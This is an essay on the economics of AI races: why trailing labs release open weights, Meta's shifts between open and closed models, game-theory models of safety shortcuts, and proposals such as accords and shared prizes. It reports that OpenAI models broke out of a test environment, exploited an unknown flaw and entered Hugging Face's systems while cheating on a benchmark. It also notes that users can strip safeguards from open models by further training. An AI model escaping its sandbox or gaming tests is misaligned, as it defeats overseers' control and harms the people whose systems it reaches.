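
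In return, the lab gets users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in March 2025 that developers had downloaded its Llama models a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Users also improve what they download. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. These figures measure interest better than income, since a download may lead to no use.

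Users who run a model themselves also pay for the computing, which helps a lab that is short of chips. Free models push down what rivals can charge. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports that cheap open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot led American firms to lower their prices and build cheaper models.

### A gamble or a price cut

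Wispaper (2026) summarises a game-theory paper in which every developer starts with a closed model. A developer that is far enough behind gains by opening its model because, in this reading, it has nothing to lose. The leader doesn't gain, because openness would help its rivals more than itself.

On the other reading, a company releases open weights to lower the price of something its customers need alongside its main product. You On AI's *Commodity Complementation* traces this idea to a 2002 essay by the software developer Joel Spolsky, who gave IBM's support for the free operating system Linux as an example. The technology analyst Ben Thompson later applied it to Llama. Meta earns its money from advertising, so cheap AI helps its main business whoever builds the model. Zuckerberg made a related point in 2024, saying that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies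 that sell access to their models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

Releasing a model's weights can be a safe move for one lab and a gamble for another. Suppose two trailing labs each earn 5 a year by selling access to a second-rate model. The first belongs to an advertising company that would gain 8 a year if AI became cheaper, so it gives up 5 to get 8, with little uncertainty. The second has no other business. If it releases its model, there is a one-in-ten chance that the model becomes the standard and brings in 40 a year from hosting and support, so on average it gives up 5 to get 4. It should still release the weights if it needs 30 a year to pay for its next model, because the 5 it earns from selling access would not keep it in the race.

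Only the second lab is gambling as the trailing firm does in the theory, and only with its income. The model already exists, so releasing it doesn't make the lab's research less predictable.

Openness also affects a laggard's reasons for gambling on research. If free models reduce the value of first place, a laggard has less to gain from a long shot at overtaking the leader. And if a lab found a better approach by leaving the leader's path, releasing its model openly would reveal that approach to the leader, which the laggard in Cabral's model would rather avoid.

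Axios argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the signers of a July 2026 letter supporting them. Nvidia benefits from every extra model that needs its chips, and it isn't behind anyone in its own market. Google and OpenAI signed later although most of their models are closed, so signing is weaker evidence of a company's position than releasing a model's weights. Anthropic had not signed.

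The two readings differ on whether open weights will last. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls the practice "strategic market openness" and expects competition for technological leadership to sustain and perhaps expand it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. An advertising or cloud company can afford to give models away indefinitely, but a start-up must find another source of income before its investors lose patience.

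### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta is the best test of the rule because it has changed its policy while its rivals mostly kept theirs. It released the first Llama in February 2023 and kept publishing the weights of its main models through 2025. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that this gave Meta influence over the industry while rivals captured more of the revenue. Llama trailed the best closed models, so the early years fit the rule.

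In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, partly in response to DeepSeek, according to TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race*. Critics alleged that the training data contained answers to benchmark tests. Meta also delayed the largest model, Behemoth. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, citing the risks of superintelligence.

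Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new team, with closed weights in April 2026. It offered the model only in its own apps and to selected partners, and acknowledged gaps in coding and long autonomous tasks (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the models its rivals sell. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

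Meta's turn to a closed model doesn't fit the rule. La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* (2026) says that Meta made this change after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, when it should have been most open under the rule. Even if Meta had nearly caught up by the time it released Muse Spark, it was still behind, and its caution about openness dates from the previous summer, when it was further back.

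In July 2026 Meta began selling access to Muse Spark. It charged less than most rivals, and Zuckerberg said other labs' prices had "very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Meta was already putting pressure on prices with a closed model, which it could subsidise from advertising, so a lab that only wants to lower its rivals' prices doesn't have to release its weights.

On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model distilled from Muse Spark. It also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg argued that America needed open models to compete with China's, and that power over AI should not belong to a few companies.

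On Monday, October 12, Meta announced Muse Wonder, its strongest model, but did not release its weights. That Thursday, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks this was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on the Intelligence Index by about a point. Meta had already released version 1.3 by then.

| Date | Meta's position | What Meta did | Does the rule fit? |
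|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Behind | Released its main Llama models | Yes |
| April 2026 | Slightly behind | Kept Muse Spark closed | No |
| August 2026 | Behind | Opened a small model and promised a larger one | Partly; its best model stayed closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Close to the front | Kept Muse Wonder closed | Roughly |
| 15 October 2026 | Close to the front | Released Muse Spark Open | No |

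The relative strength of Meta's models can explain why it closed one and opened another within three days, while its own position in the race can't. Muse Spark Open was weaker than Muse Wonder, so releasing it gave away little that Meta still hoped to sell at a high price. A better rule for Meta in 2026 is that it opens a model once it has a stronger one to sell. That rule doesn't fit the Llama years, when Meta wasn't relying on selling access to its models.

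Money may also help explain Meta's turn to closed weights in April 2026. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion and capital spending of $34.9 billion, more than the $32.8 billion in cash its operations generated. A company spending on that scale has a reason to charge for its models, even if advertising could fund them. Meta has not given this as its reason, and Zuckerberg's statements in 2025 stressed safety.

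Muse Spark Open's licence also has restrictions. According to Lambert, any company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement to deploy the model in its products, and products built on the model must display "Built with Muse". He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst cases.

The October release was at most a mild gamble. Meta knew how good the model was, had already earned some money from it, and could see how Chinese labs had fared with their own releases. The main uncertainty was how many people would use it. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, so Meta had reason to expect a good response even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger.

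### Leaders, start-ups and Chinese labs

OpenAI also released weights without being behind. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) says OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was weaker than the best closed ones, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Like Meta in October 2026, OpenAI released the weights of its weaker model while selling access to the stronger one.

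Pressure from laggards may have contributed to OpenAI's move toward open weights. On January 31, 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*. If so, the leader was responding to a laggard, and its move was closer to covering than to gambling.

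The Chinese labs fit the simple rule best, because they trail and release their strongest models or something close to them. But they have trailed throughout, so their record can't show whether the gap causes the openness. Alibaba has another reason to release its models, since it charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud service. Labs without enough chips to serve a large market lose less by letting others run their models. The rule would gain support if Chinese labs closed their models as they caught up, with chips and prices unchanged.

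According to Lambert, several providers of open models already use licence terms like Meta's to collect a share of what other companies earn by hosting their models.

A start-up with no customers has little revenue to lose by releasing its weights. The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023, four months after its founding, by posting a download link without a launch event. By October 2026 it had announced the scores of a new model, Mistral Large 4, but had not yet published the weights. Reflection, an American start-up, announced its first model, Beam, at about the same time. Lambert points out that Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either company had released the weights of its new one.

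That sequence shows why open weights are a bigger gamble for start-ups than for richer companies. Users can switch to a better free model at no cost, and a company that already gives its model away can't keep them by cutting the price. Reflection depends on its models more than Meta does, and a richer company's free release could take most of the attention Reflection hoped to win.

Thinking Machines, the company behind the looped transformer, would have a business reason to support open models even if it led the rankings. Its Tinker service lets customers adapt outside models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, so it depends on those models being freely available. The company was also a founding member of an alliance that Nvidia launched to promote open models. Sacra's *Llama Risks Thinking Machines' Valuation* warns, however, that customers who can take their adapted model elsewhere will expect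 low prices.

### Why a weak model may be worth more open

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) explains why labs open weaker models and close stronger ones. In their model, a developer chooses how open to make a base model, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist and moves the cost of running the model to its users. The developer gives up some of its share of the revenue but gains reputation.

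Suppose the developer keeps half the revenue from a closed model, a fully open model brings it a reputation worth 0.3 per unit of final performance, and running costs are 0.1 per unit. A weak base model with a performance of 0.1 then earns its developer 0.04 if almost closed and 0.065 if fully open. A strong one with a performance of 1 earns 0.40 if almost closed but loses 0.57 if fully open.

Specialists add 0.45 to the performance of either model when it is fully open. That multiplies the weak model's performance by more than five but raises the strong model's by less than half. The comparison also depends on the cost of opening, which Qiu and colleagues assume rises with performance because better models need more documentation and safety work. Without that cost, the strong model would earn 0.435 when fully open, slightly more than when almost closed.

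Qiu and colleagues report that real releases follow the same pattern, with Google among the companies that open weaker models alongside stronger closed ones. But their theoretical model has only one developer, so it has no leader or laggard. It predicts openness from an AI model's quality, regardless of who built it.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The model of Xu and colleagues, whose current version dates from November 2026, does include competition. An incumbent developer supplies an AI model to a deployer, a company that builds an application on it. The incumbent is the only supplier in the first period, but in the second an entrant offers a rival AI model at a low fee. The incumbent chooses its fee and its openness at the start, knowing that the deployer may leave.

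The deployer decides how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model, and its customers use the application more when Q is higher. Openness, η, lowers the cost of the work:

cost in the first period = cQ² / (1 + η)

The constant c sets how expensive adaptation is. In the second period, a deployer that switches to the entrant can reuse what the incumbent published, such as tools and configurations, which divides its cost by 1 + η. A deployer that stays with the incumbent can use what its staff learned about the incumbent's model, which divides its cost by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is the deployer's first-period work and k is the strength of learning.

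Both suppliers are as open as possible in the second period, because no later rival can exploit it, and both charge the low fee. These terms cancel out, and the deployer stays if:

kQ₁ ≥ η

Openness therefore encourages the deployer to do more work and learn more, which gives it a reason to stay with the incumbent, but openness also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt. For any fee, the incumbent can keep the deployer only if it limits η.

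In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, each unit of use earns the deployer 5 before fees, the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, c is 1 and openness can't exceed 1.5. Their formulas give these results:

| Strength of learning, k | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Supplier in the second period | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Entrant | 7.81 |
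| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent | 7.92 |
| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | Incumbent | 8.33 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent | 9.00 |

When k is 0.10, the deployer learns so little that the incumbent could keep it only by cutting openness to 0.14. The deployer would then do much less work in the first period, and the incumbent's total profit would be 6.79. The incumbent earns more with the Harvest strategy, in which it opens everything, charges the high fee while it is the only supplier, and then lets the deployer leave.

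Once k passes about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile for the incumbent. In this case, called Defend, the incumbent still charges the high fee but cuts openness sharply to make the entrant's model harder to adopt. As k rises further, the deployer's own experience does more to keep it from switching, and the incumbent can relax the restriction.

When k rises above about 0.24, the incumbent switches to the low fee. In this case, called Dominate, the deployer does three times as much first-period work as in Defend at a k of 0.20, and learns so much that it stays even though the model is nearly fully open. Openness falls once, when the incumbent begins to compete for the deployer, and rises again as learning becomes enough to keep it.

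Harvest supports part of the laggard story. A developer that expects to lose its customers has little to protect, so it releases everything. A trailing lab whose users can switch easily is in much the same position. But Dominate leads to nearly the same openness, even though the incumbent there has the firmest hold on its customer. Openness alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer is weak or strong, but the fee would help, since it is high under Harvest and low under Dominate.

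The incumbent is also a poor stand-in for a trailing lab. It moves first and has the market to itself in the first period. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two AI models are equally capable, so neither side has a gap to close. Nothing in their theoretical model is random, and the incumbent knows whether the deployer will stay. The theory can therefore explain openness as a calculated commercial choice, but it can't show whether trailing labs gamble.

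Another difficulty is that Xu and colleagues let their incumbent charge a fee of 2.5 even when it is fully open. They have in mind a developer such as Alibaba, which publishes models and sells a service for running them. But other hosts can run public weights and undercut that fee, as seven platforms can with Muse Spark Open. Meta's licence may limit this competition, but only as far as Meta enforces it. With such competition, Harvest would bring in less than the model implies, and a lab would need some other reason to open its best work.

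Xu and colleagues caution that k can't be inferred from counts of users and derived models, because a better product or stronger marketing would also keep customers. They propose giving application teams different amounts of experience with one model, then measuring how much work each team needs to reach the same quality on new tasks with that model and with a rival model. If experience carried over fully to the rival, the incumbent would have no advantage from that experience, and openness would only make it easier for customers to leave.

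## Whether trailing labs take more risk with safety

The theory of variance gives a trailing lab no special reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so makes a lab faster, and a small gain in speed helps the leader about as much. A large gain, however, helps the trailing lab far more.

In the one-round race, the gap is again 10 points and the standard deviation 5. Winning is worth 100. Either firm can skip a round of safety tests, which adds 6 points to its progress and a 1% chance of a disaster. If the leader plays safe, skipping the tests raises the laggard's chance of winning from 2.3% to 21.2%, a gain worth 18.9. The laggard should skip them unless it would lose more than about 1,890 in a disaster, or 19 times the value of winning. If the laggard plays safe, the leader already wins 97.7% of the time, so skipping the tests can raise its chance by at most 2.3 percentage points. The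 leader therefore keeps the tests if it would lose more than 230 in a disaster.

Six extra points move the laggard closer to the middle of the bell curve, where each point adds more to the chance of winning, and move the leader further from it. The table shows the largest loss from a disaster at which each firm would still take this shortcut if its rival did not.

| Gap | Laggard accepts up to | Leader accepts up to |
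|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,850 | 3,850 |
| 3 | 4,510 | 2,380 |
| 5 | 4,210 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 1,890 | 220 |
| 15 | 350 | 13 |

The laggard is more willing than the leader at every gap above zero. But both firms are much more willing in a close race than in a lopsided one, so a lab's recklessness may reflect a close rival rather than a trailing position. A leader that would not cut corners first may still do so in response to the laggard. At a gap of 10, the laggard's shortcut lowers the leader's chance of winning to 78.8%, and the leader can restore it to 97.7% by taking the shortcut too. Both have then taken the extra risk without either gaining ground. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies can keep matching each other's cuts until winning is barely worthwhile.

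The table includes only costs to the firm itself. Harm to outsiders counts only if the firm has to pay for it, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would simply bankrupt the firm responsible, and its rival plays safe. At a gap of 10, a disaster would make the leader lose both the prize it was about to win and the rest of its business, so it refuses the shortcut only if that business is worth more than about 120. The laggard refuses only if its business is worth more than about 1,870. A rich company that trails may therefore be more careful than a start-up that leads.

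*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster that would strike everyone might not deter anyone. If a firm expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system whenever the firm holds back, the chance of disaster is the same either way, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the firm's choice. In the example, the size does matter, because the rival isn't taking the shortcut and a firm that refuses it avoids the extra 1% risk.

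### Models in which a close race is worst

Much of the later work on safety in AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is "enmity", how much a team minds a rival's success. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

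Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by g. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − g, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth s − g to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as s is no more than g/e, and the leader chooses exactly that much safety:

leader's safety = g / e, up to a maximum of 1

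If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance, and one that is a point ahead takes no risk.

The leader always wins in this model, so it never matters how careless the laggard would have been. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They call the effect of a lead on the chance of winning "decisiveness". For an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, at which a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73% of the time, their equations give these results:

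| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 9% |

The trailing team takes far more risk than the leader, but the race becomes safer as the gap widens, because the leader uses its advantage to take more precautions and usually wins. A race between level teams is also safer when luck matters more, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Two level teams would choose a safety of 0.56 if decisiveness were 4, and would take every precaution if it were 2 or less.

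Misjudging the gap between rivals can make a race more dangerous. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief pushed the United States into a hasty build-up. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. AI labs face a similar problem because they can test only the models their rivals have released.

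### A laggard with a fair chance

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are tied. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. The state that knows more can deploy an equally powerful system more safely. In one illustration, a laggard that deploys the best system it can build runs an 11% risk of disaster, while a state one step further along can match that system with a 1% risk. A laggard that catches up can therefore compete with much less risk.

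A trailing lab gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder system might succeed. Suppose the lab is sure to lose if it waits, and that winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. Deploying now leaves it better off by e if it wins and worse off by 1 − e if there is a disaster. With an 11% risk of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the lab deploys if e is above about 0.27. With a 5% chance of winning, it deploys only if e is above about 0.69. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this to a foot race, in which runners with no hope give up and those who could win only by cutting a corner are the ones tempted to cheat.

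In both kinds of model, a race is safest when the laggard has no realistic chance of winning. They give different results for smaller gaps because they make different assumptions about knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge helps a team win, but the safety of its system depends only on how careful the team is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that knows less builds a more dangerous system. AI could fit either description. A trailing lab reaches a given capability months after the leader, so it can use safety methods that other labs have published in the meantime, but it may have fewer people and chips for testing its systems.

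*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a race between two countries that can pause or pursue superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they race. When the countries are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely harmful. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Real countries that are behind may not behave this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

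### Firms that would stop if their rivals did

In some models, a firm's willingness to stop developing a technology depends less on its position than on what it expects its rival to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two identical firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm.

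When the hazard is low, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When it is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. In one example, a firm whose rival never advanced from the starting level would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two firms that advance together may continue to about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. They go no further if each can see immediately that the other has stopped. If each takes long enough to find out, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain.

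*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which one firm can be ahead and both can pause and restart. A threshold representing the state of safety research rises at a steady rate, and the hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above it. In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing firm always races until it catches up with the leader, while the leader may pause until either safety research or the trailing firm catches up. The trailing firm's racing adds no hazard while it is behind, so a trailing lab that works at full speed is not necessarily reckless.

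The leader slows down only if it expects the laggard to slow down once they are level. In one example where the rival keeps racing regardless, the leader earns 0.340 times its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.345 times by racing from the start, so it races. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms keep new models secret for longer, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

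### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's record with chatbots fits the idea that a firm becomes less cautious when it falls behind. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to press reports, Google's managers told staff in December that the company had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. By January Google was planning to accept more risk in its releases. In February 2023 it announced a chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement in which Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong. It opened Bard to the first users in March.

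Google was no poorer in March than it had been in November, so ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the change. ChatGPT put Google behind, but it also showed that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, which made a mistake less damaging for any company. Google may also have been copying its rival's move rather than reacting to the gap. In the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players copied a rival's unsafe move more reliably than they reacted to falling behind. Google's managers worried mostly about embarrassment in 2022, so the episode is weak evidence of how a lab would treat a risk of catastrophe.

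### Safety grades and public promises

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, graded seven AI companies on safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta got a D, and two Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek, got an F.

The grades roughly follow how advanced the companies were, except for xAI. Its Grok 4 was close to the best models that month, yet xAI got the same grade as Meta, which was well behind. The Chinese labs are behind the American ones, but they also have different laws and usually differ in what they publish, which affects their grades on an index that rewards published safety policies. Telling whether falling behind made a company less careful would also take grades for the same companies over several years, as their positions in the race changed.

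Public statements suggest that leaders would welcome a slower race. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

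Fudenberg and Koh's models predict these preferences when the hazard is high. Musk's support fits less well with the idea that laggards want to race, because xAI was not among the leaders. But support requires no sacrifice until somebody has to slow down. Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits, which would give a leader a selfish reason to favour it.

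### Weights that nobody can recall

Trailing labs differ most visibly from leading ones in releasing the weights of their best models more often. Amodei objects that nobody can revoke or update released weights, which means a flaw can last as long as people keep copies. Suppose a flaw creates a 1% chance of serious misuse each month. If the lab runs the model only on its own computers and fixes the flaw after a month, the total risk is 1%. If the lab has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but people who want the flaw can keep the old one, and over three years the risk adds up to about 30%.

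An open release also lets users weaken a model's safeguards by training it further. They can do this to Muse Spark Open even though Meta gave it extra safety training. Nvidia, which supports open weights, accepts in a post quoted by Axios that people may misuse open models this way, but says such risks are not unique to open systems.

A trailing lab can create this hazard without being careless, since it may test its model as thoroughly as a leader would and still have no remedy for a flaw the tests missed. The commercial reasons for openness don't account for this, because most of the harm would fall on other people. In the terms of the worked example, releasing the weights adds a small chance of disaster but offers a large benefit to a firm with few other ways to win customers.

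Open weights can also reduce harm. In July 2026, when the model-hosting company Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of an attack on its systems, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds. Axios reports that the company used open models on its own computers instead. An old open model may also become less dangerous as defenders get better tools. The 30% in the example assumes the flaw stays equally dangerous for three years. That is probably too pessimistic for most software flaws, since people can fix the software an attacker would target.

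### The strongest models belong to the leaders

According to Axios, models from OpenAI, a leading lab, broke out of a testing environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI keeps most of its models' weights private, but that did not prevent the attack.

A leader can be more careful than its rivals and still create more hazard, because its models are more capable. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, hazard grows by a factor of about 2.2 for every two units of technology. If the hazard from each lab's models grew at that rate, a lab two units behind could be twice as careless as the leader and still be slightly less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh go further and assume that only the more advanced firm creates hazard.

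Their assumption fits a disaster that happens when somebody first crosses an unknown threshold, such as losing control of a system that improves itself, but it fits misuse less well. If the leader's model can help someone attack a power grid, the leader can monitor its users and block some requests. A trailing lab that reaches the same level a few months later and publishes the weights gives up most of that control. The best Chinese labs are about four to nine months behind, so a leader that slows down to deal with a dangerous capability may have little time before someone else releases it.

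The July incident is weak evidence about which labs are more careful. Leading labs have the strongest models and more resources to test them, so they have more chances to discover that a model will break out. A trailing lab with no such incident may have safer or weaker models, or may test them less. A fair comparison would give every lab's models the same opportunities to misbehave and adjust for capability.

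### Flatter prizes

In these models, one way to make a race safer is to make second place more valuable, which reduces what either firm can gain from a shortcut. If the loser in the worked example received 50, the laggard would refuse the shortcut once its loss from a disaster exceeded about 945, instead of 1,890, and the leader's limit would fall from 230 to 115.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a loser that shares in the winner's success has less enmity. If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team knows the other's, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a clause under which firms promise in advance to share extremely large profits. The promise has to be binding, because a firm that won the race would have a strong incentive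 to break it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for first place. The main figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three labs racing at full speed get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that labs spend on making models more capable would lengthen this stage to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

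In Gan's calculation, removing the contest closes more than 90% of that difference, even though each lab still ignores the harm it does to the others. The share is smaller if the labs start counting that harm before the contest is removed, and the average over the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan assumes that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The calculation therefore shows how important the prize would be if labs raced that hard, but is not evidence that they do.

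Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings on capability immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This would be more open than releasing a finished model's weights. It would also give every discovery to people outside the agreement, including foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse it.

### Agreed minimum standards

A ban on the shortcut helps both firms when both would otherwise take it, since neither gains any ground. In the worked example with a gap of 10, this happens if each firm would lose less than about 220 in a disaster. If each would lose between 220 and 1,890, the leader wants to do whatever the laggard does and the laggard wants to do the opposite, as in matching pennies. A ban still helps both, because the leader would otherwise take the shortcut often enough to cancel out what the laggard could gain. The laggard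 should refuse a ban if the leader would not copy its shortcut, for example because the leader would lose more than 1,890 in a disaster and the laggard would lose less than that. The ban would then lower the laggard's chance of winning from 21.2% to 2.3%. A lab that has fallen behind therefore has the strongest reason to refuse a ban when it has much less to lose from a disaster than the leader does.

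Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, but no Chinese lab did. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. In the model, even a rule that made every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. If a single lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

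Gan's model treats safety only as a matter of computing power and time, so standards could work better than it implies if audits catch specific dangers, such as an AI system that escapes from its test environment. Standards could also backfire, because Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that making a powerful technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. In one example, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, but the trailing state can hold back if the risk is slightly higher. Lowering the risk from 18% to 16% would then increase the overall danger.

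### A protected lead

Keeping the laggard far behind makes the race safer in most of these models, provided the leader uses its lead for safety. In the worked example, neither firm takes the shortcut at a gap of 15 if each would lose more than about 350 in a disaster. At a gap of 10, the loss would have to exceed 1,890. Having fewer rivals also makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, five teams that know each other's capabilities have an 83% chance of disaster, compared with 67% for two.

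American limits on the chips that Chinese labs can buy may protect a lead in this way, but they could also leave a laggard in the dangerous middle position that *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes, too far behind to compete safely but close enough to win by taking a risk. To avoid that, the United States would have to keep the gap so wide that the laggard believed the race was hopeless. This is doubtful, because several Chinese models have come close to the American ones in 2026.

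*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcement if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them, so one competitor's progress in a single year could end the chance of a deal.
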